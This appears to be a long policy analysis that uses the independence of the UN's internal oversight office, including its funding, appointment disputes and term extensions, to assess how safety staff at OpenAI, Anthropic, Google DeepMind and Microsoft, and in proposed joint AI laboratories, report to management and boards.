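The United Nations protects the head of its internal oversight office from dismissal much better than the US government protects its inspectors general. The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits, investigates and evaluates the Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General. Its head serves a single five-year term, and the Secretary-General can remove the head only for cause and with the approval of the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit. No Secretary-General appears to have dismissed a head of OIOS since the office opened in 1994. But management has kept considerable influence over the office's money and senior posts, and in 2024 the Secretary-General proposed keeping its head in office for two more years.

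### The rules of 1994

The General Assembly created OIOS in July 1994 through resolution 48/218 B. Another UN watchdog, the Joint Inspection Unit, had called for independent oversight that combined auditing, inspection, evaluation and investigation. The United States had also been pressing for a UN inspector general.

The United Nations' *Extension of the appointment of the Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services* (2024), a note by Secretary-General António Guterres, restates the rules for the head of the office. The head must be an expert in a field such as auditing, investigation, law or public administration. The Secretary-General appoints the head after consulting member states, and the General Assembly approves the appointment. The post should rotate among regions, and a new head should not normally come from the same country as the previous one.

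The resolution gives OIOS "operational independence" under the Secretary-General's authority, which means it can start, carry out and report on any audit or investigation it considers necessary without asking permission. Its head is still accountable to the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' 2019 call for candidates, *Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services*. OIOS's *Who we are* describes "dual reporting lines" to the Assembly and the Secretary-General.

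| Power | Who holds it at OIOS |
|---|---|
| Appointing the head | Secretary-General, after consulting member states and with the Assembly's approval |
| Dismissing the head | Secretary-General, for cause only and with the Assembly's approval |
| Giving the head a second term | Nobody, under the 1994 rules |
| Choosing what to audit or investigate | OIOS |
| Approving the budget | Assembly, on a proposal prepared within the Secretariat |
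| Managing staff | Head of OIOS, under authority delegated by the Secretary-General |
| Granting access to people and files | OIOS has an unrestricted right |
| Editing reports to the Assembly | Nobody outside OIOS |

OIOS has limited authority over its staff. Its *How we work* claims only "a certain degree of autonomy and control" over personnel and resources, and that control is delegated by the head of the organisation OIOS audits.

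The Assembly's approval of a new head is also a fairly weak check, because the Assembly considers only the Secretary-General's choice. The Secretary-General's note on the 2010 appointment, the United Nations' *Appointment of the Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services* (2010), was dated 26 July. The Assembly approved Carman Lapointe-Young two days later, according to Devex's *Canadian Auditor is New Chief of UN Watchdog Office*. It could have refused an obviously unsuitable candidate, but it had little time to find out whether a better one existed.

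In October 2019 it approved Fatoumata Ndiaye of Senegal. According to OIOS's *Leadership*, she had directed OIOS's audit division and then become deputy executive director for management at UNICEF, the UN's children's fund. That career gave her useful knowledge of how both auditors and managers work. But someone who has moved from oversight to management and back might hope to do so again. The rules in Guterres's note include no ban on later UN employment like the one that applies to members of the World Bank's Inspection Panel.

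### From a draft report to the Assembly

Suppose OIOS finds that a UN office has paid for generators that never arrived. The auditors send the office a draft so that its managers can correct errors, respond to the findings and say which recommendations they accept. OIOS decides what the final report contains. It then sends the report to the Secretary-General, or to the manager he has delegated the matter to, and can also send it to the Assembly.

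A 2004 resolution prevents the Secretary-General from softening OIOS reports before they reach the Assembly. OIOS submits them directly and in its own words, and the Secretary-General can comment only in a separate document. Any member state can also ask for the original version of a report that OIOS has not sent to the Assembly. The head of OIOS may edit that version, or in extraordinary cases withhold it, to protect confidential information or the rights of people under investigation, but must explain why.

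This is strong protection for a body with two reporting lines, because it lets the Secretary-General answer criticism but not remove it. The main limit is that very few reports go to the Assembly. In the year to June 2024, OIOS issued 252 reports on work other than peace operations and provided six to the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (2024). A government could request any of the other 246, but it would first have to know which one was important.

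Managers can also easily avoid an open dispute by accepting a recommendation and then doing nothing, which attracts much less attention than rejecting it. They accepted all but four of the 706 recommendations in those reports. Yet 1,209 recommendations were still open at the end of June 2024, and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, complained that about 48% were overdue. Some of the delay may come from a lack of money or from recommendations that take years to carry out.

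A joint AI laboratory would have to close this gap for urgent safety findings. Otherwise, the director-general could accept a recommendation to fix a model's safeguards, and the training run could finish before anyone noticed that the safeguards were still broken. The safety authority could attach a deadline to each recommendation and halt the run automatically if the recommendation had not been carried out by then.

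### Oil-for-Food and the price of an audit

Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, managers had much more control over their auditors than one might expect from the 1994 rules. From 1996 to 2003, the programme allowed Iraq, then under UN sanctions, to sell oil and spend the proceeds on food and other humanitarian goods. The programme paid for its own internal audits, so OIOS needed money from the managers it was auditing.

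An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found in an interim report in February 2005 that the internal auditors had too few staff and too little money, and had paid too little attention to the headquarters work behind the programme's contracts. It also warned that auditors become too deferential to managers who decide whether to fund them. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reviewed the audits at about the same time and reported that the UN had assigned two to six auditors to a programme worth tens of billions of dollars. GAO also reported that the programme's executive director had refused to approve a risk assessment of one headquarters division, citing a lack of money.

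The refusal may have been made in good faith, but it had the same effect as an order not to investigate. The inquiry later found that more than 2,000 companies had been involved in illicit payments to the Iraqi government. More auditors might have given the Assembly an earlier and clearer account of the problem. They would not necessarily have stopped the payments, since member states on the Security Council's sanctions committee also reviewed contracts and let overpriced ones through.

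In July 2006, OIOS asked for a different way of funding its work. The *Report of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on proposals for strengthening* (2006) called the existing funding arrangement the main obstacle to OIOS's independence. The UN's regular budget provided only about a third of its money, and OIOS had to negotiate for almost all the rest with the bodies it oversaw. The department responsible for management also reviewed OIOS's draft budget, and OIOS then had to settle the figures with the UN's Controller, whose budget office it audited.

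OIOS could use money from one body only for work on that body. If it wanted five auditors for a dangerous programme but the programme's managers would pay for only two, it couldn't bring in three auditors paid for by a safer peacekeeping mission. The most dangerous programme could therefore get the least scrutiny, even if no manager intended to obstruct oversight.

Peacekeeping missions had a better arrangement, because a formula funded one professional auditor for every $100 million in a mission's budget. This left less to negotiate, although the formula was based on a mission's size and not its risks. OIOS admitted that it could not point to any budget cut managers had made to restrict its work, so its case rested on their ability to make one.

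### Half a reform

Under the proposal, OIOS would plan its work according to risk, discuss the plan with the Secretary-General, and calculate the cost. It would then submit the plan and the cost to an independent audit committee for agreement. The Assembly would approve a single budget, and the Secretariat would pay OIOS the full amount before dividing the cost among its programmes. Managers could no longer negotiate the number of auditors, though they could still object to their share of the cost.

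An external review commissioned for the Assembly had also recommended a single budget. The reviewers wanted management to decide how much risk the UN would tolerate, and the size of the oversight office to follow from that decision. OIOS wanted the Assembly to approve the level of risk. Managers know operations better, and somebody has to stop an overseer from demanding unlimited money. But a director-general who could set the acceptable risk of missing a dangerous flaw would in effect set the safety authority's budget.

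The same reviewers wanted to move OIOS's investigators into the UN's legal office and leave evaluation to programme managers, with help from the management department. OIOS objected that the legal office advises the Secretariat and must primarily protect its interests. OIOS had an interest in keeping its staff, but the objection was sound, since investigators might need to examine officials whom the lawyers were advising. An OIOS (2025) organisation chart still shows the divisions for auditing, investigations, and inspection and evaluation under one head.

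The Assembly adopted the advisory part of the funding reform. In June 2007 it set the terms of reference for the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, a small group of outside experts that examines OIOS's budget and effectiveness. OIOS had insisted that such a committee should have no authority over the oversight bodies. The committee can therefore advise the Assembly that OIOS needs more money but can't provide the money itself.

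OIOS did not get the single budget. The UN Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2024) covers OIOS's part of the regular programme budget for 2025, while the committee reports separately on the money OIOS receives from the peacekeeping account. The Assembly's latest five-year review of OIOS, which ended in April 2025, produced a resolution with only two operative paragraphs, neither about funding. The committee gives OIOS an independent advocate in budget talks, but after almost 20 years the office still depends on several sources of money.

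The committee's recent comments suggest that OIOS's funding or staffing is not keeping up with the work. In October 2024 the committee's chair told the Assembly's budget committee he was concerned about the growing number of investigations, the time they took and the resulting backlog. His committee also tracks how many cases OIOS refers back to management. A referral may be sensible for a petty complaint, but each one returns an allegation to the management OIOS was created to check.

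The Group of 77 complained at the same meeting about a high vacancy rate at OIOS. It also wanted OIOS to recruit from countries with few or no staff in the office, where 70 of the 280 staff came from just four member states. Wider recruitment could make the office more trusted, but it has little to do with the office's independence from management.

### The cuts of 2026

The UN's recent budget cuts came on top of these vacancies. The Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January, according to Foreign Policy In Focus's *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). Guterres had proposed deeper cuts of 15% in resources and nearly 19% in staff. In July the Assembly also cut the peacekeeping budget by 10%, to $5.1 billion. For 2027 Guterres has proposed cutting the regular budget by another 1.2% and abolishing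 or downgrading more posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

These totals don't show how much OIOS lost, and there's no sign that anyone cut its budget to punish it. But both cuts could affect OIOS because it receives money from both budgets. If the old formula of one auditor for every $100 million still applied across peacekeeping, the July cut would reduce the number of auditors from about 57 to 51. The formula would protect the auditors from a hostile manager but not from a general shortage of money. Closing offices and moving staff also create new opportunities for waste and fraud, so more audits may be needed when there is less money for them.

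Checks on the budget may also have been weaker than usual. The Secretariat had to assemble the whole 2026 budget in less than six weeks, its Controller said in Gulf Today's *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2026). The audit advisory committee did report on OIOS's part of the budget, and the United Nations (2026) draft budget resolution refers to that report. But an advisory committee has less influence when delegates must settle thousands of other figures in a few weeks.

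An approved budget doesn't guarantee that the money will be available, because many states pay their contributions late. Foreign Policy In Focus puts the UN's payment problem at $4.2 billion. When cash is short, someone in the Secretariat must decide which vacancies to fill and which bills to pay first. OIOS's 2006 proposal would have required the Secretariat to give OIOS its full approved budget. An AI laboratory could go further by having member states pay for several years of safety work in advance, into an account that the director-general doesn't control.

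### The investigations director

Inga-Britt Ahlenius, a former Swedish auditor general, ran OIOS from 2005 to 2010 and had a long dispute with Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon over who should direct its investigations division. She wanted Robert Appleton, a former US prosecutor. He had led an OIOS task force on fraud in UN purchasing, which closed at the end of 2008. Ban's office refused to approve him, and the division went without a permanent director for years.

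Ahlenius described the dispute in a 50-page memo to Ban when she left in July 2010. According to the Washington Post, which obtained the memo, she accused him of undermining her office's independence and of trying to set up an investigations unit to compete with hers. She also thought the whole Secretariat was in decay. Ban's advisers replied that the recruitment rules required her to put women forward for the investigations post, which she had not done, and that the final choice was Ban's. His chief of staff, Vijay Nambiar, called her account unbalanced. He said that Ban respected the operational independence of OIOS but that she still had to follow the normal hiring rules.

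Both sides had a reasonable argument. An overseer who could ignore recruitment rules might fill the office with friends, and a rule to consider women for senior posts does little to threaten independence. But the director of investigations may have to investigate the Secretary-General's closest colleagues. If the Secretary-General can reject candidates until he gets one he likes, he can influence investigations without interfering in them directly. The memo is one party's account of the dispute, written after years of bad relations.

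No neutral body was in a position to settle the dispute. The existing audit advisory committee could have decided whether Ahlenius had followed the rules, but it had only an advisory role. The full Assembly was too large to settle a quarrel over one recruitment. In October 2010, three months after Ahlenius had left, the Assembly's budget committee expressed strong support for OIOS and the advisory committee and welcomed the new head of OIOS, according to the United Nations' *Budget Committee Takes Up Annual Reports by Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2010).

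Her protection from dismissal seems to have worked, since she argued with the Secretary-General over a senior appointment and still stayed until the end of her term. But she didn't get the director she wanted, and that probably mattered more to the investigators than whether she kept her job.

For the joint laboratory, this suggests giving the head of the safety authority the final choice of senior staff, within published rules. The director-general could object that the head had broken a rule, and an outside panel could decide within, say, 30 days. If the panel missed the deadline, the candidate would start work, so a delay would no longer help the director-general.

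### A five-year term in its eighth year

Ndiaye's five-year term began on 25 October 2019 and should have ended on 24 October 2024. That August, Guterres proposed that the Assembly keep her for two more years as an exception to the 1994 rules. In his note, he praised her leadership and argued that OIOS needed continuity while it finished a series of external reviews and acted on the results. The reviews were late because the UN had decided to do them one after another instead of all at once.

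The argument for continuity has some merit, because a new head might have needed months to understand the reviews. But the Assembly had endorsed the slower timetable in its 2020–21 session, so the UN had several years to plan for a change of head. When the Assembly completed its own review of OIOS in April 2025, it didn't mention the external reviews in its resolution.

Ndiaye stayed on after October 2024. The organisation chart from February 2025 lists her as head, and so did OIOS's website in early August 2026, on the page that describes the term as non-renewable. *OIOS*, the Finnish Foreign Ministry's copy of the advertisement for her job, gives 28 July 2026 as the deadline for applications. These dates fit an extension to 24 October 2026, so the Assembly probably approved Guterres's proposal, although none of these documents records its decision.

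In October 2024, about two weeks before Ndiaye's original term ended, the Group of 77 called for full application of the 1994 resolution "without exceptions", though it did not mention her case. In April 2025 the Assembly reaffirmed the single five-year term and asked the Secretary-General to ensure that "future appointments" followed the rules. The budget committee had adopted the text without a vote. The wording allowed Ndiaye to finish her two extra years while discouraging the next Secretary-General from asking for a similar extension.

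Ndiaye had a five-year term and then the prospect of two more years, proposed by the man whose organisation she audited. A single term is meant to remove the reason to please management near its end, and the prospect of an extension brings that reason back. The Venice Commission does recommend a seven-year term for an ombudsman, but Ndiaye did not have seven years from the start.

In the earlier inequality, an overseer with a protected term and no hope of a later job with management valued objecting at 30 and lost only 12 by doing so. Suppose that an extension would be worth 50 to this overseer, and that objecting would reduce the chance of getting one by 40 percentage points. The expected loss from objecting then rises by 20 to 32, which is more than 30, so the overseer stays silent. If the overseer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will offer an extension, the added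 loss falls to 5 and the overseer still objects. The harm therefore depends on how likely future heads think another exception is, and the Assembly's reminder in 2025 may help keep that expectation low.

There is no evidence that Ndiaye softened any finding. In October 2024 she told the budget committee that OIOS had received effective cooperation and that nobody had inappropriately limited its work. This may well be true, but Guterres had proposed extending her term two months earlier, which gave anyone inclined to doubt her a reason to do so. A fixed term protects an honest overseer's credibility as well as their job, and the extension weakened that protection even if it didn't change anything she wrote.

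### An open succession

By early December 2026, six weeks after the proposed extension would have run out, the UN did not appear to have announced a successor. Guterres's term ends on 31 December (Massoud, 2026, *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit*). If he and the Assembly choose the next head of OIOS before then, that person will oversee a Secretary-General who played no part in the choice. If the decision is delayed until 2027, the new Secretary-General will choose their own overseer. The two could then start and finish their terms at almost the same time, since a Secretary-General's term also lasts five years.

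A late appointment has caused problems before. During one earlier gap, before consultations on a new head had finished, the UN asked its Legal Counsel to oversee OIOS temporarily, according to a UN record. This put the whole office under the head of the legal department. In 2006, OIOS gave good reasons why even its investigators shouldn't work in that department.

A permanent deputy would be a better stand-in, but only if the post is filled. OIOS's February 2025 chart shows an assistant secretary-general post, just below the head, with no name beside it, which suggests a vacancy. A laboratory could require its council to start looking for a new head a year before the term ends, and require the old head to leave on the last day even if only the deputy is ready to take over.

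OIOS's experience also shows why a rule against dismissal offers only limited protection. A Secretary-General needs a cause and the Assembly's support to remove the head of OIOS, but management can leave a senior post vacant or an audit without money simply by doing nothing, and the member states then have to notice and act. Each of these decisions can have a respectable explanation, such as a tight budget, a recruitment rule or the need for continuity, which may even be true. The rule on reports has probably held up best because OIOS sends its reports to the Assembly itself, so the Secretary-General cannot lawfully stop them through inaction.

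## Where safety bodies report in AI companies and in plans for a joint laboratory

The head of the UN's oversight office serves a single term and can lose the job only for cause. AI companies don't appear to promise similar protection to the people who run their safety work. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, executives make the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given some power to bodies above management, but they disclose much more about those bodies than about the jobs of the safety staff who would have to alert them.

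### OpenAI's committee and its power to halt a release

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that makes ChatGPT. It has a 26% stake and can appoint and remove all the company's directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this arrangement in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

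The committee was much weaker at first. When OpenAI (2024) created it, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. By November 2025, the computer scientist Zico Kolter led a panel of four, according to Fortune (2025). Delaware's attorney general also set a condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so OpenAI seems to have met the minimum a few weeks before the deadline.

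Many of the other Foundation directors still sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The restructuring agreements offer a partial safeguard by requiring the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, calls this concession crucial but doubts that the committee has an effective right to approve or block what the company does. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a director who wants the revenue can sincerely argue that a quick release serves the mission.

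Most safety decisions start outside the committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the most capable models. OpenAI's leadership (Altman or someone he designates) approves or rejects its recommendations, and the committee oversees these decisions.

Suppose the group recommends three more weeks of testing and Altman rejects the advice on a Monday, with the release due on Thursday. The committee could stop the release, but somebody would have to alert its part-time members and explain the test results to them by Wednesday. The people best placed to brief the members work for Altman. OpenAI could adapt the OCC's rule on disagreements with a bank's chief executive by requiring every rejected recommendation to reach the committee before the release.

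The committee's power to halt a release might also not cover training runs or OpenAI's own use of unreleased models. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest risk level, but management is again the first to decide whether those safeguards are adequate.

Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company's leadership appointed the advisory group's chair and members for one-year terms, which it could renew. A member who wanted a second year therefore had some reason to avoid annoying the leadership. OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed who sets the pay of its senior safety staff, or whether anyone outside management must approve their dismissal.

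In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers the company's released models and, in some cases, internal use of models that might get around human oversight. The separate Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's decisions on the most serious risks.

### David Robinson's resignation

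David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026 after three and a half years, led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. That job gave him a close view of the launches, but no account of his departure suggests that he could have stopped one. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his argument as being about culture rather than a missing rule. He wrote in an Atlantic essay that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

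Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's view in the essay that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards guaranteed periodic failures. He also thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. If he's right, a better reporting line would help only if the body at the top were willing to reject that approach. A committee that believed in learning from releases might seldom halt them, even with full power to do so.

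OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The News International also reported that the company was pausing training at the time. OpenAI can evidently slow down, but this doesn't show that its safety staff can make it slow down. Robinson is one former employee, and his essay is better evidence of how the work felt than of who had the authority to decide.

Bot Mutiny also mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. It notes that TechCrunch, whose story it relays, did not report any link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but when management alone decides such a case, colleagues can't easily tell whether the leak was the real reason, and the doubt may make them more cautious.

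### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more of the decision to a named safety official. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, oversees resources for the policy and decides how to interpret it.

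Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, only after making these decisions. They must include the internal feedback, so the directors should at least see objections that management overruled.

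The board and the Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with rivals. For example, Anthropic might argue that a model's help with hacking adds little danger because competitors' models offer the same help. The exception is sensible because a company under commercial pressure can always find a reckless competitor to compare itself with. But management prepares the argument, so it has some influence over how heavily the case seems to depend on the comparison.

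The chief executive and the RSO must both approve a plan, which suggests the RSO can block it. However, the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints, pays and can dismiss the RSO. A chief executive who could replace the RSO would in practice control both approvals.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, and someone that close to the research is likely to know about important decisions. But he would also be judging work he helped to lead, at a company he co-founded. Bank CROs who sat among the executives had similar access and a similar problem, though few were founders.

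The routes for reporting breaches of the policy are clearer. Staff can report anonymously, and they can choose between the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, they must be able to take it to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company rejected, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

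Anthropic also shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, so management would find it hard to mislead the board without many people noticing. Those employees would still have to decide to speak up, and most of them presumably depend on management for pay and promotion.

### The Trust above Anthropic's board

The Trust's main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House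 official.

The Trust elected both of them, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so neither owed the seat to the founders' votes. But one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust had therefore lost its majority, and its directors could be outvoted whenever the two groups divided. The founders hadn't taken the majority away, since the Trust could fill the seat itself. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which makes them less dependent on management than if the chief executive decided who stayed.

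In April the Trust also gained the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic looks for reviewers whose income doesn't depend entirely on AI companies. The Trust therefore doesn't have to rely only on management for information. But the board and the Trust may consider the report before the review arrives, because reviewers have 30 days to comment and Anthropic doesn't yet promise to wait for them.

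Critics disagree about how far the Trust would protect safety in a serious dispute. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but that he hadn't seen an explicit rule sending release decisions to the board. The Trust's power to replace directors is a strong way to correct a company's overall direction, but it is poorly suited to a dispute over a release due the following week.

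Shareholders can't easily step in either. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside investors can enforce the Trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the sale, few investors could hold that much. Sharma also asks whether a company can afford to obey its own safety staff, and suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. This advice applies whatever the reporting line, because an RSO who knows that a delay would cause a financial crisis has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable.

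### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, Google draws up a plan for managing the risk, and internal councils review and approve it. The framework names two councils at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one at Google. When Google DeepMind described its two councils, co-founder Shane Legg led the one for extreme risks, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the other. Legg and Ibrahim have the rank to stop a project, but they are part of the management that wants it to succeed.

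Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the final decision on a risky model to executive officers or their delegates. Unlike the others, it explicitly puts the process under the company's independent internal auditors as well as its board. An auditor who reports to the board could check whether the executives followed their own rules, although probably not before a given release.

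| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision on a risky model | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and RSO | Internal councils | Executive officers or delegates |
| Specific power above management | Foundation committee can halt a release | Board and Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | None in the framework | General board oversight and internal audit |
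| Who sets the head of safety's pay | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who can dismiss the head of safety | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Even where the rules are undisclosed, a board may have to approve a senior executive's pay or dismissal, so the chief executive may not decide alone. But an employee considering an objection can't be reassured by a protection they don't know about, and outsiders can't check whether it exists. Publishing the rules on pay and dismissal would be easy for a company and would reveal nothing useful to a competitor.

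### What Europe and California require

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than any of these policies to the structure that regulators expect of banks. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. All four of these developers signed. The code asks them to divide responsibility for systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm to society from the most capable models, among four roles.

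| Role | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Managing the risk | Executives who run the relevant business |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
| Checking that the system works | A head of internal audit or similar, who gives assurance to the board or another independent body |

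The rule that the monitoring executive shouldn't also run research or product development would be hard to reconcile with giving the monitoring role to a chief science officer. Anthropic did that in 2024, if the RSO's post is its monitoring role. But the table describes only one accepted way to comply, and a company can argue that another division of responsibilities suits it better. Under the code, companies should also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power, and give staff who assess risks enough independence to judge them without bias.

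The code doesn't give the board sole power to dismiss the monitoring executive, as EU law does for a bank's head of risk. It also doesn't require the executive to report to both the chief executive and the board, as the Federal Reserve requires of a bank's chief risk officer. A company could follow the code closely and still let its chief executive cut the monitoring executive's bonus after an awkward objection. The European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models in August 2026, so regulators have had little time to show how strictly they will interpret the code.

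California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the companies. Large developers must publish a framework, which must include the internal governance practices they use to make sure they follow it. The law doesn't prescribe a risk officer, a board committee or a reporting line. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives its promises more force than a voluntary policy would have. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

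The law does more for individual employees. Large developers must let staff who work on the most serious risks report concerns anonymously, and must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least quarterly, they must also share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except that anyone accused in a report doesn't receive that report. This gives directors information that a chief executive might prefer them not to have. But the other officers receive the same information, so an employee who complains about a whole management team may worry that one of its members will work out who sent the complaint.

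### An internal auditor for AI developers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, which first appeared in 2023, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that developers create a team to evaluate their risk management. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

He argues that the risks are hard to manage because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, a company can't easily prevent harm once a model is in use, and copies of a model can spread quickly. Developers also didn't seem to follow the best practices of other industries. An internal auditor could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

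Suppose a chief executive approves 12 releases in a year, and safety staff object to three of them. An auditor with access to the drafts could tell the board that two of the objections were in the drafts but not in the final reports. Each decision might have looked reasonable at the time, and a director who read only the final reports would struggle to see the pattern. The auditor would not need to be a better judge of AI models than the safety staff to find it.

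Schuett accepts that an audit function might not be enough, but presents it as an obvious first step that developers shouldn't skip. Other companies' experience supports his caution, since most North American audit heads report functionally to a board and many have still faced pressure to change findings. An AI company would also struggle to hire auditors who understood the models but had neither worked with the people who build them nor hoped to.

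Auditors mostly examine past decisions, so they can't replace an official with the power to stop a training run. But they could protect that official by telling the board when management ignored, bypassed or punished an objection. Anthropic's policy provides for something partly similar: about once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

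The EU code's assurance role resembles Schuett's proposal and is perhaps the strongest official support for it, although the code presents an internal audit function as one option. Not all stock exchanges require listed companies to have internal auditors either. The New York Stock Exchange does, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list its shares, doesn't. Even where companies have internal auditors, they may spend most of their time on the accounts.

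### Whom safety staff would answer to in a joint laboratory

Proposals for a joint AI laboratory usually explain why states should build one but seldom specify who could stop its director-general. Many advocates call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. At CERN, a council of member states appoints the director-general, and the unit responsible for health, safety and environmental protection reports to the director-general. A laboratory closely modelled on CERN would therefore also have its safety unit report to management.

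CERN did go further on its most alarming question, which was whether the Large Hadron Collider might create dangerous black holes, as some people feared before it started in 2008. A group of physicists, most of them linked to CERN, concluded that the machine was safe. The Scientific Policy Committee, made up of outside scientists who advise the council, then reviewed and endorsed their report. This gave the member states a second opinion that didn't come through the director-general, which would also be useful for an AI laboratory. But the physicists could point to cosmic rays, which have produced similar collisions in nature for billions of years, and a new AI model has no comparable natural record.

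*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, uses CERN as a model for a joint project on AI safety research. The project would give researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. The proposal mainly covers what the project would do and what might make it fail, such as drawing safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. It doesn't design an internal safety authority or settle who could dismiss that authority's head.

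The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would need such an authority much more. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis want it to be focused on safety, highly secure and jointly supported by its member states, but none of these features determines whether the safety staff would answer to the consortium's director or to the states. A monopoly would remove the excuse that a rival will build the dangerous model anyway, but it would also leave a dismissed safety official with no other developer to join.

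*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is more useful here because it separates the laboratory from its regulator. One international body would run joint AI research, a safety commission would set limits on AI development, and a tribunal would settle disputes. The laboratory's director would probably be unable to cut a commission official's pay. But an outside commission may learn about a problem later than someone inside the laboratory. The same governments would also back both bodies, so separating them wouldn't create opposition if those governments all wanted a model quickly.

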